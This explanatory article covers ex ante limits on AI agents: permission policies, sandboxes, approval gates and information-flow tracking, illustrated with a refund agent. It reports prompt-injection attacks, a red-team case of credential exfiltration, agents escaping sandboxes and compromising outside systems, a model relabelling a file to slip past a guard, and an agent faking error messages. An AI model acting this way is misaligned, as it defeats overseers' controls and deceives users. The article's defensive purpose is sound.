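# Ex ante constraints on AI agents: permissions, sandboxes, rate limits and context limits

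## What are ex ante constraints on an AI agent?

An ex ante constraint on an AI agent is a limit, enforced by software or people outside the agent's model, that stops or bounds an action before it takes effect. The common kinds are permissions, sandboxes, rate limits, limits on context and memory, and approval gates. *Ex ante* is Latin for "from before". Its counterpart is *ex post*, "from after", which describes sanctions that follow a violation, such as a fine or a suspension.

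Agents need such limits because they can act directly. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still decides whether to act on it, but an agent with access to a payment system can move money itself. Most of the ideas behind these limits come from 1970s computer security, when engineers had to let shared machines run programs that nobody fully trusted.

### The agent loop, and one refund

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model does the planning but produces only output, which other software, called the harness, turns into actions. The harness then feeds the results back to the model as new input.

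*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, possibly after hundreds of tool calls.

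OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* includes a customer-service agent with two tools, one that tracks an order and one that starts a refund. Suppose a customer tells such an agent that a $60 lamp arrived broken. The model first requests the tracking tool, and the harness looks up the order and adds the price and delivery date to the prompt. The model's next output looks roughly like this:

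`{"name": "initiate_refund_process", "arguments": {"order_id": "5512", "amount": 60}}`

No money moves until the harness acts on the request. It finds the function named in the request and runs it with the arguments given there. The function contacts the payment service using the shop's credentials, the service credits the customer's card, and the confirmation becomes part of the next prompt.

Developers can put a check at each of these handovers. The harness can screen the customer's message before the model reads it, compare the requested amount with the order record before running the function, or hold the call until an employee approves it. The function can run in an isolated process whose only network route leads to the payment service. The payment service can refuse any amount above a ceiling, whoever sends the request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes ready-made versions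 of several of these checks, including checks on a tool call's arguments and results and a pause for a human decision before a side effect. The position of a check matters, because a check on the agent's final answer runs after the money has been sent and can't stop the refund.

### Tendencies, limits and consequences

OpenAI's guide also describes an attack in which the sender of a message tells this agent to ignore its instructions and refund them $1,000. Text that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction is called a prompt injection. The shop can deal with this danger in three ways. It can influence what the agent tends to do, by choosing a model trained to resist such messages and by stating in the prompt that refunds must not exceed the order price. It can limit what the agent can do, by using a refund function that rejects any amount above that price. Or it can respond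 after the agent has made the refund, by reclaiming the money and taking the refund tool away.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, call the first approach intrinsic guardrails and the second external guardrails, and they treat punishment after the act as deterrence. They point out that deterrence works only through what agents are disposed to do. A sanction prevents the next bad refund only if the agent or its owner changes course in response, whereas a ceiling in the refund function requires no response from anyone. The ceiling is not always the better choice, however, and economists have studied when punishment is cheaper.

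A developer can get quite far with tendencies alone, going by the figures in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. On a benchmark of prompt injections, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The second figure is still low, but an attacker who can message a shop all day can make 100 attempts.

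The same account describes a much worse failure, from an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting the coding agent Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. The researcher designed this single prompt to cause the failure, so the result doesn't measure how reliable the agent is in everyday use. It does show a limit of training. Nothing about the instruction looked anomalous, because it came from the legitimate user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials outside the files the agent could reach.

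Relying on consequences has its own weakness, because the record of a violation may be erased or may not reveal what went wrong. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder described "compromise recording", which accepts that a break-in may succeed but ensures that it leaves a trace, as when a thief has to damage a flimsy filing cabinet to get past its strong padlock. They wrote that computer systems rarely used this approach because a clever intruder can undo the traces. An agent's log may be intact and still be useless. Anthropic's engineers observe that after a poisoned document has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows a successful and authorised call.

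### The allowed set

Formally, let *A* be the set of all actions the model could request, meaning every tool call with every possible argument. Let *s* be the current state, which includes the order record, the refunds already paid and the customer's identity. An ex ante constraint defines an allowed set *A(s)* ⊆ *A*. The model may output any action in *A*, but the harness executes it only if it is in *A(s)*. Otherwise, the model receives an error.

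For the shop, *A(s)* might contain a refund only if the order belongs to the customer in the conversation and the amount is no more than the price paid minus any earlier refund. The set then contains the $60 refund for the lamp but not the $1,000 refund. After the $60 refund is made, *s* changes, and the set no longer contains a second refund for the same lamp.

The state can also include what the agent has read. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models a monitor that keeps a list of the tools an agent holds. A trusted input can add tools to the list, and reading untrusted text removes certain tools. Under a rule like that, the order agent could lose its refund tool as soon as it opened a customer's attachment.

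These constraints are attractive because their guarantees do not depend on the model. If no sequence of allowed actions leads to an outcome, no model can produce that outcome through the channels the rule covers, however confused or manipulated it is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that narrowing the set of permitted actions preserves every earlier exclusion, as long as the rules keep their meaning and the enforcement works. Adding a sentence to a prompt offers no such assurance, since it may change the model's behaviour in cases its writer never considered.

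But this guarantees only that the agent's actions comply with the rule. Suppose the lamp arrived intact and the customer is lying. The $60 refund is still in *A(s)*, because the software can check the order number and amount but not the lamp's condition. For Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the important boundary is between meaning that a rule can decide and meaning that it cannot. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such rules, also notes that the monitor can't enforce a requirement the policy omits. Even a correct rule can fail if it relies on bad data. A monitor that looks up an address in a compromised directory will approve the wrong recipient even though it applies its rule correctly.

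### What each constraint bounds

Constraints differ in what they limit and in which part of the risk they change. Anthropic's engineers split the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which they call the blast radius. They say better training has steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each new capability or kind of access.

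| Constraint | What it bounds | Example for the refund agent | Part of the risk it mainly changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Which actions the agent may take | Refunds only on this customer's orders, up to the price paid | Damage; also rules some failures out altogether |
| Sandbox | Where code runs and what it can reach | The refund function can contact the payment service and nothing else | Damage |
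| Rate limits and quotas | How much the agent does, and how fast | At most 20 refunds an hour | Total damage; the chance of any single wrong refund stays the same |
| Context and memory limits | What the model reads and what the agent stores for later | Attachments stay out of the prompt; the agent keeps no notes between customers | Likelihood |
| Approval gates | Which actions wait for a decision | Refunds above $100 wait for an employee | Likelihood that a costly action goes through |

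A little notation makes the split exact. Write *π(a | s)* for the probability that the model requests action *a* in state *s*, and *h(a)* for the harm if that action takes effect, counting harmless actions as zero. Refused actions cause no harm, so the expected harm of one step is

*R(s)* = Σ *π(a | s)* · *h(a)*, summed over the actions in *A(s)*,

and this can never exceed the largest *h(a)* in *A(s)*. Training and prompts change *π*. Permissions and sandboxes change *A(s)*, which removes terms from the sum and can lower the maximum. The maximum does not depend on *π* at all, so it holds even if an attacker dictates every word the model produces. Context limits are the odd case, since they are external limits that work by changing *π*: an injection that never reaches the prompt cannot influence the output.

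Under the limits in the table, the agent can lose the shop at most 20 × $100 = $2,000 an hour, not counting refunds that an employee approves. If the developer halves the model's error rate, the expected loss from errors also halves, but the worst case is still $2,000. If the shop lowers the approval threshold to $50, the worst case falls to $1,000 even if the model makes as many mistakes as before. However, more honest customers then have to wait for an employee.

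Approval gates are the least mechanical of these constraints because they depend on the attention of the person who approves. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests may have been fine, but the company also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. OpenAI's guide suggests rating each tool by factors such as whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, and pausing for approval only when a tool is risky. Under that scheme, an agent could track an order without approval but would need it to issue a refund.

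### The reference monitor

The design behind most of these limits dates from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report written by a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders off the machine, but the panel worried about a malicious user who was authorised to use it and could run any program he liked. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The panel drew the list as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write", so each row is in effect an allowed set.

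An agent's operator is in much the same position as the Air Force, with the model in place of the arbitrary program. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) even calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output the system must validate before executing it.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, impossible for programs to bypass, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The operating system GCOS III did not meet these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the supervisor software that acted on the program's behalf ran without that check. If the supervisor was counted as part of the mechanism, the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify.

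Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder gave the field its standard vocabulary. Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Least privilege means each program and each user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. They also advised designers to refuse access by default and list what is permitted, which is now called an allowlist. They reasoned that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block someone, who soon complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets access through and may go unnoticed.

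Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. A conventional application has a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that with a language model, there is no program to write that list for. The task arrives in a user's message and can change halfway through. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that permissions that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent with no access to a sensitive file may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. In the shop, permission to edit a customer's bank details and permission to issue refunds each look routine, but together they let an agent send money to a stranger. A reviewer therefore has to consider the sequences of actions that *A(s)* allows, as well as each individual action.

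Anderson's requirements apply to any enforcement point, the place between an agent and a resource where each request is checked. The hardest requirement to meet in practice may be that the agent can never bypass this check. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from other providers have to enforce their own limits. A shop that guards its refund function but also gives the agent a general tool for web requests may have left the agent another way to reach the payment service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around their sandboxes during internal training and evaluation. The sandboxes blocked direct connections to the internet, but a shared service for downloading software packages would make outside requests for the agents. The agents used it to reach the internet and to communicate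 between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and they went on to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The agent must also be unable to alter the enforcement point. In *Agenra*'s design, the agent may submit calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. A refund ceiling stated only in the prompt does not meet this requirement, because an attacker's message enters the same stream of text and the agent may follow it instead. The ceiling should be in code and settings that the agent's tools cannot modify.

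A simple check, such as a comparison between two amounts, is much easier to test than a second language model that judges whether a refund seems reasonable. No exact specification exists for what such a model will permit, and hostile text can fool it too. Anthropic's automatic approver for Claude Code, a model of this kind, misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should catch, and the company recommends using it inside a sandbox, not in place of one. Its engineers also report that the mature components in their products, such as hypervisors and system-call filters, have held up, while the flaws appeared in parts they built themselves, including a custom network proxy. This is one company's experience, but it fits the panel's 1972 advice to keep the mechanism small enough to check.

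## How do permissions decide which tool calls an agent may make?

A permission policy is a written description of the allowed set *A(s)*, and a permission check is the code that tests whether a tool call is in that set.

### One check, step by step

A small policy for the refund agent might look like this:

```
agent: refund-agent    owner: the shop    customer: C (from the login)

forbid  refund(order, amount)  if amount > 500
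refer   refund(order, amount)  if order belongs to C
                               and amount <= price paid - already refunded
                               and amount > 100
allow   refund(order, amount)  if order belongs to C
                               and amount <= price paid - already refunded
                               and 0 < amount <= 100
allow   track(order)           if order belongs to C
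deny    everything else
```

The harness first identifies the agent making the call, its owner and the customer it is serving. It takes these facts from the login session and the agent's credentials, because anyone can type a name into a chat. It then finds the rules for the requested tool and checks the call's arguments against their conditions. It allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person. The $60 refund for the lamp goes through, the $1,000 refund is denied under the forbid rule, and a $180 refund on a $180 order waits for an employee to decide. A call to a tool for editing bank details matches no rule, so the harness denies it.

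*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) works in nearly this way. It checks forbid rules before allow rules, so a broad permission can't override a specific prohibition, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. After blocking a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message to the model.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, add requirements, which are conditions that must hold whenever they apply. Their decision rule is:

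allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (every rule evaluates without error)

The last condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the shop has not already refunded the order, and the refund record fails to load. LEANGUARD denies the call, because treating the missing record as proof that no refund exists could lead the shop to pay twice. It also records each approved call before running it, so an agent can't repeat a one-time operation while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

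In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, describes a policy for a refund tool. The policy checks the agent's identity and requires the amount to be below $500. Brooker presents it as a rule that no prompt can bypass, but it doesn't check the order, so it would allow a $499 refund on a $60 lamp unless the refund service itself compared the refund with the price. LEANGUARD uses the order record from the shop's own database, not the model's claims about the order, so an injected note claiming that the customer has already agreed doesn't affect the decision.

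Sankar and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks with five fairly small Qwen models. Without the guard, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the shop's, airline's or phone company's records. With the guard, they executed none. The blocked calls included 338 changes the customer had not confirmed and 268 actions on something the customer did not own. A language model used as a judge still found breaches of the companies' written policies in 5.6% of guarded conversations, down from 9.7% without the guard. The judge makes mistakes, but some breaches are expected because the formal rules covered only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls could enforce.

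### Tool lists and credentials

A tool allowlist is the simplest permission rule. If the refund agent has no tool for editing bank details, nobody needs to decide when it may edit them. But the harness has to apply the list when it executes a call, not only when it shows the model its options. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that an open-source agent, JARVIS, ran tools outside the list of candidates in all five test runs. The model made up tool names without any attacker involved, and the harness ran them because they happened to exist in the full catalogue.

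Short lists of permissions can keep agents from completing ordinary tasks. In a second test, on a prompt-injection benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% because many of them required changing data.

The agent's policy governs calls that pass through the harness, while a credential, such as an access token, determines what the payment service will accept from whoever holds it. If the agent's process holds the shop's master key, a single way around the harness exposes the whole account. A scoped credential might permit only refunds, on one account, up to $100 each. An expiring credential might stop working after ten minutes, which limits how long a thief can use it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for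 attacks through cloud services.

The narrowest credential authorises a single action. When an employee approves a $180 refund, the harness can issue a token tied to that order and amount. The token becomes invalid after one use or if the order changes. LEANGUARD treats customer confirmations this way. If approvals weren't tied to specific requests, an agent could obtain approval for one refund and use it for another.

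### Authority that only shrinks

In Progent, a language model writes the policy from the user's request before reading anything untrusted. It then revises the policy as the work proceeds, because an agent's task can change halfway through. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The agent then finds that Alice wants a summary of recent mail posted to Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting messages.

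A separate program, a logic solver, compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, the new policy permits nothing extra and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. Suppose one of the emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the injection causes the policy-writing model to propose a policy that allows sending email, the solver detects that this permission is new, and the approver can refuse it.

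On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted injections, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver's guarantee contributed little to that reduction, because the test approved every proposed policy expansion to imitate a careless user. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, so most of the benefit came from a language model guessing well which tools a task would need. Only 6% of policy updates required a decision, so a careful user would have had few to review.

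Authority should also shrink when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the order agent may refund up to $100 and can ask a finance agent that may refund up to $500. If the finance agent uses its full authority on every request, an attacker who controls the order agent can obtain $500 by asking. For this job, the finance agent should have only the permissions that both agents hold:

*A*(job) = *A*(order agent) ∩ *A*(finance agent)

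Each further handover intersects the set again, so no chain of delegation can add a permission that the first agent lacked.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

A policy can approve every call correctly and still permit a leak. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a distribution list. Each step is an authorised use of its tool, but the last one sends confidential salaries to people who shouldn't see them. Inspecting the email call can't easily prevent this, because the summary looks like any other text. Banning email would stop the leak but also block much legitimate work, so the check has to take into account where the text came from.

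ChainCaps attaches to every piece of data a budget, which is the set of places where that data may still go. When a tool combines inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is

*B(y)* = *Pass(t)* ∩ *B(x*₁*)* ∩ … ∩ *B(x*ₖ*)*

where *Pass(t)* is the most that tool *t* may pass on. If the salaries permit only display to the user and the web figures permit display and email, the summary permits only display, and the harness refuses to email it. An intersection never adds a member, so no amount of summarising or reformatting can restore the right to send the data. The difficult part is the model itself. Once salaries have entered the prompt, anything the model writes afterwards might contain them, so ChainCaps applies the reduced budget to all later output. This blocks some harmless work. On difficult legitimate tasks, clearing the record between tasks reduced the share of wrongly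 blocked runs from 45% to 20%.

Across 82 test tasks and five models, ChainCaps reduced the attack success rate from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed at least 96% of the legitimate tasks. The results depend heavily on how operators describe each tool and data source. In one comparison, the system blocked every attack with expert descriptions but only 27.3% with naive ones. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) identifies one cause. If someone labels a confidential source as public, its data starts with permission to leave, and later steps usually don't remove that permission.

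Some rules apply to a whole run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The agent breaks this rule by omitting a call, so there is no call for a per-call check to refuse. CaMeLoT checks the agent's complete plan before executing any of it, so the agent must write the plan in advance.

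### CaMeL and the price of tracking origins

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, makes the agent write such a plan. A privileged model writes a short program from the trusted request and never receives untrusted content. A separate, quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools, and returns only values for the program to use. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

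Suppose an employee asks the agent to settle the claim on order 5512, for which the customer has attached a courier's report. The plan might be:

```
order  = get_order("5512")
report = read_attachment("5512")
broken = quarantined_model("Does this report say the lamp is broken?", report)
if broken:
    refund(order.id, order.price)
```

If the report contains a hidden instruction to refund $1,000, that instruction cannot add a line to this program, because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the report. At worst, the hidden text makes the quarantined model return the wrong answer about the lamp, and the agent pays $60 that it shouldn't.

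Separating the models does not protect the values passed to tools. If the plan took the refund amount from the report, an attacker could write in a larger number. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks those labels before each tool call. A policy could require refund amounts to come only from the order database.

These checks stop attacks, but they also stop agents from completing many ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two different models. With the policy checks on, it completed 18 of 48 runs with each model, and no attack succeeded in the runs that finished. With the checks off, it completed 32 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and a few attacks succeeded. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, compares defences on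 all of AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Progent completed 59, but at least 20 attacks against it succeeded.

Many of the lost tasks resemble "pay the bill in this file", where the amount and the recipient have to come from an untrusted document. Garby and colleagues built a successor, RANDORI, whose planning model can declare in advance that particular untrusted values are acceptable. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks were on one task, in which the agent had to pay as a file instructed and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels of origin can't stop this attack, because a false bill in the right file has the same origin as a genuine one.

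The tracking can also miss leaks. Suppose a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low. Anyone who sees that the variable is unchanged can infer that the balance is not low. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL still treats the variable as public, because the assignment that would have marked it as private never ran. They proved mathematically that their own interpreter prevents this class of leak.

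CaMeL can also fail when one agent passes data to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents, one to query a database, one to send notifications and one to coordinate them. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinator treated the database contents as untrusted, but pasted a summary of them into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels so that data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The flaw therefore seems hard to exploit with generic attacks.

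### The POLIS delegation experiment

Given these costs, a developer might prefer to explain the rule to the model and trust it to comply. Abdullah X (2026) compared the two approaches in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, which reports the first study from the POLIS research programme. In the study, a planning agent works for an organisation, Alpha, and holds a restricted file. It can pass the task to a specialist at Alpha or at another organisation, Beta, but the file may go to Beta only after it has been approved for sharing or sanitised with authorisation. The agent can take up to six actions, which include delegating the task, transforming the file, requesting approval and refusing.

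To make compliance progressively less attractive, the experiment awarded 10, 8, 5 or 2 points for the internal route, but always 10 for the external route, or 9 with approval. A quarter of the scenarios also contained a trap in which an ordinary transformation, such as relabelling the file, could switch its visible permission to "allowed" although the original restriction still applied. The experiment combined six business settings, four reward levels and four scenario types into 96 scenarios. Four models played each one, giving 384 episodes per condition.

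| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed within the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt stating the rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that reads the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that reads the original authority | 0 | 367 |

All 22 violations under the weaker guard happened in the relabelling scenarios, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of them. In one run, it noted that the policy blocked the external route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. The weaker guard worked as designed, but it relied on a label the agent could change. The stronger guard allowed the file's release only after approval or authorised sanitisation, so relabelling had no effect.

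The detailed prompt therefore worked better than an enforced rule, which shows that code enforcing the wrong condition can be worse than a clear instruction. It doesn't show that prompts are better than code, because the two groups received different information. The prompt explained that relabelling does not lift a restriction, whereas agents under the weaker guard learned only that the guard checked the file's visible policy, which may have pointed some of them to the gap.

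The detailed prompt and the stronger guard both resulted in zero violations, but for different reasons. Under the detailed prompt, no agent attempted a forbidden action. Under the stronger guard, agents attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. The prompt's result depends on how four models behaved on these tasks, and 384 episodes without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of about 1%. The guard's result follows from its design and would hold even for a model that attempted a violation every time. In a further test with reworded tasks, violations rose to 1.7% under the detailed prompt and stayed at zero under the stronger guard, which supports this interpretation.

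The setting was small and artificial, and only the planning agent was a language model, so the violation rates are weak evidence about deployed systems. But the difference between an agent that doesn't attempt a violation and one that can't complete it also applies to them.

### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

Real agent software uses both kinds of rule. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source systems call a language model. They found 5,017 constraints around those calls, ranging from limits on input length to approval of tool calls. Code enforced 78% of the constraints. However, of those placed in the request to the model, 67% had no check on whether the model complied. Code could easily have checked 268 of these, such as a limit on the length of a list.

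The 78% also makes the systems look safer than they are, because it counts only the rules that developers thought to write. To find the missing rules, Weng and colleagues gave language models a description of each call's job, but not the code, and had them derive the constraints the call needed. Human reviewers checked the results. Although 82% of the calls had code checks both before and after them, only 5.3% met every expected constraint. Most of the 1,697 gaps were harmless, but the researchers traced 114 to a path along which a bad output could do damage. These came from 60 underlying faults, of which the researchers triggered 38. Small code patches stopped the original exploit in all 38 cases.

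Some of the faults were in the permission checks themselves. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional component that uses a model to check whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the model's reply was empty or unreadable, or the request failed, the code returned "allow". Skyvern, which operates a web browser, computed a denial correctly, but the code that performed the click never read it.

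Commercial products have a similar mixture. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 production agents as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write policy rules, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted directories. Many of the policy rules were plain-language files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which work only if the model follows them. None of the 21 let users label data by how far to trust it, the kind of information CaMeL and ChainCaps need. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the concept's difficulty, since few users think about their files in terms of information flow.

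### What agents do after a refusal

After a refusal, the model usually looks for another way to finish the task. In the POLIS experiment, agents under the stronger guard had an attempt blocked in 51 episodes. They completed the task within the rules in 44 of these and did not finish it in the other seven. Under the weaker guard, agents recovered safely in 22 of 32 such episodes but went on to break the rule in eight. An agent that looks for alternatives will sometimes find a gap in the policy, so replanning is safe only if every route the policy still allows is safe.

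The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. With the more detailed denial, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered 48 actions instead of 34. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest.

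Software can sometimes correct a denied call without the model. When an agent tries to spend 70 units but only 40 remain in the budget, a program can propose 40 if the task allows a smaller amount. In an offline test on 252 denials caused by argument values, LEANGUARD found a permitted alternative for 88, typically in two milliseconds.

Worse, an agent may fake a system failure when it has no acceptable reply left. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) reports a trial in which a GPT-4o banking agent, threatened by a user, produced three fake Python error messages and then resumed normal service. To study this behavior, the researchers blocked a user's request and added instructions that progressively ruled out honest replies, such as admitting to being an AI or citing a policy. While honest replies remained available, the agent invented no system failures in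 360 turns. Under the harsher instructions, it invented failures in six of eight long conversations. In one, it blamed a slow handover to a billing module that did not exist.

The researchers tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and some of their instructions were extreme, so the frequency they found may not carry over to current agents. But a shop could create the same conflict by accident. If it tells its agent always to help and never to mention internal rules, and the harness then denies a refund, the agent can say little that is both true and permitted. The shop can avoid this by letting the agent say, for instance, that it can't approve the refund but an employee can review it.

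## How does a sandbox confine the code an agent runs?

An agent that can run code has many more ways around a refusal than an agent with a few fixed tools. Suppose the shop gives its agent a command line and asks it to reconcile a month of refunds across several spreadsheets. The agent writes a Python script and requests one tool call, `python reconcile.py`. A permission check can read that command, but the command reveals almost nothing about what the script will do.

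If the shop blocked commands that look dangerous, such as `rm`, which deletes files on Linux and macOS, the agent could still delete files through a Python script or another program that doesn't contain `rm`. Checking the script as well would catch obvious cases, but Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, implies that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever delete a particular file. The shop could block all code that the checker can't verify, but that would rule out much of the code that makes the agent useful.

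A series of commands can also do harm even when each command is harmless on its own. OpenAI describes an internal model that got around a security scanner by taking steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. People reviewing commands have the same difficulty. At launch, Claude Code asked the user to approve every file change, shell command and network request, on the assumption that developers can read commands. Anthropic now says that as agents write more ambitious commands, users find it harder to notice when the work is going off course.

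The alternative is to let the agent write any program and limit what the program can affect while it runs. To open a file, start another program or send data over a network, a program has to send a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. However the agent writes its script, an attempt to delete the refund ledger reaches the kernel as a request to delete that file, and a sandbox checks the request there.

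In the notation used earlier, a permission policy decides whether the call "run this program" is in *A(s)*. The sandbox adds a second allowed set, *B*, which contains effects such as "write to this folder". For every program *p* that the model could write,

*effects(p)* ⊆ *B*,

and nobody has to work out in advance what *p* does.

### What a sandbox isolates

The reconciliation script needs to read the spreadsheets and write one report, so the sandbox can show it a single folder and hide the rest of the disk. The sandbox can also make the spreadsheets read-only, so that a faulty script can't damage them.

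The sandbox must also separate the script from other processes (running programs). Otherwise, the script might read the memory of the employee's browser or shut down the shop's accounting software. Any program the script starts must inherit the same restrictions, or the script could use that program to escape them.

Network access determines where the code can send data and which outside systems it can affect. Many sandboxes block it by default and send any exceptions through a proxy, a program that inspects each outgoing request and forwards or refuses it. Such rules are called egress controls.

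Credentials deserve separate treatment, because a stolen one works outside the sandbox too.

The sandbox can also cap the processor time, memory and disk space the code uses. A script stuck in a loop then reaches its limit instead of freezing the machine for everyone else.

### Three ways to build the boundary

A process sandbox is the method with the least overhead. The code runs as an ordinary program on the host machine, and the host's kernel applies extra rules to its system calls. The sandbox starts almost immediately. But the code still makes system calls directly to the kernel that everything else on the machine depends on, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine.

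A container gives a program its own files and a private view of the system, but an ordinary container shares the host's kernel. Google's gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs between the program and the host's kernel. It intercepts the program's system calls, handles most of them itself, and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Code would usually have to break out of gVisor before it could attack the host. gVisor slows down programs that make many system calls, and some software doesn't run on it.

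A virtual machine isolates code further by simulating a complete computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor keeps this guest computer apart from the host. Even code that takes full control of the guest's kernel has to get past the hypervisor to reach the host. The drawback is that the second operating system takes time to start and uses memory.

| Technique | What separates the code from the host | Cost | What remains exposed |
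| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | Extra rules in the host's kernel | Low | The host's kernel, and any files the rules leave readable |
| Container with an intercepted kernel interface | A substitute kernel | Moderate | The substitute kernel and the host calls it makes |
| Virtual machine | A hypervisor and a separate guest kernel | High | The hypervisor, its simulated devices, and shared folders |

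Separation generally gets stronger down the table, but the ranking doesn't account for what each sandbox is given access to. A virtual machine with the employee's whole disk mounted inside protects less than a process sandbox that exposes one folder.

### Anthropic's three designs

The programmer Willison (2026) complains that vendors rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He makes an exception for Anthropic's account from May 2026, which describes a product for each of the three techniques.

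The chat product claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on separate servers and discards the files when the session ends. None of the code runs on the user's machine, so the main danger is to Anthropic's infrastructure and to other customers. The design limits usefulness as well as damage, because the agent can't reach the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Anthropic added a process sandbox to Claude Code, which has to work on a developer's own machine. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can read files and can write inside its workspace, but it has no network access by default. Because the agent can work within these limits without asking, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

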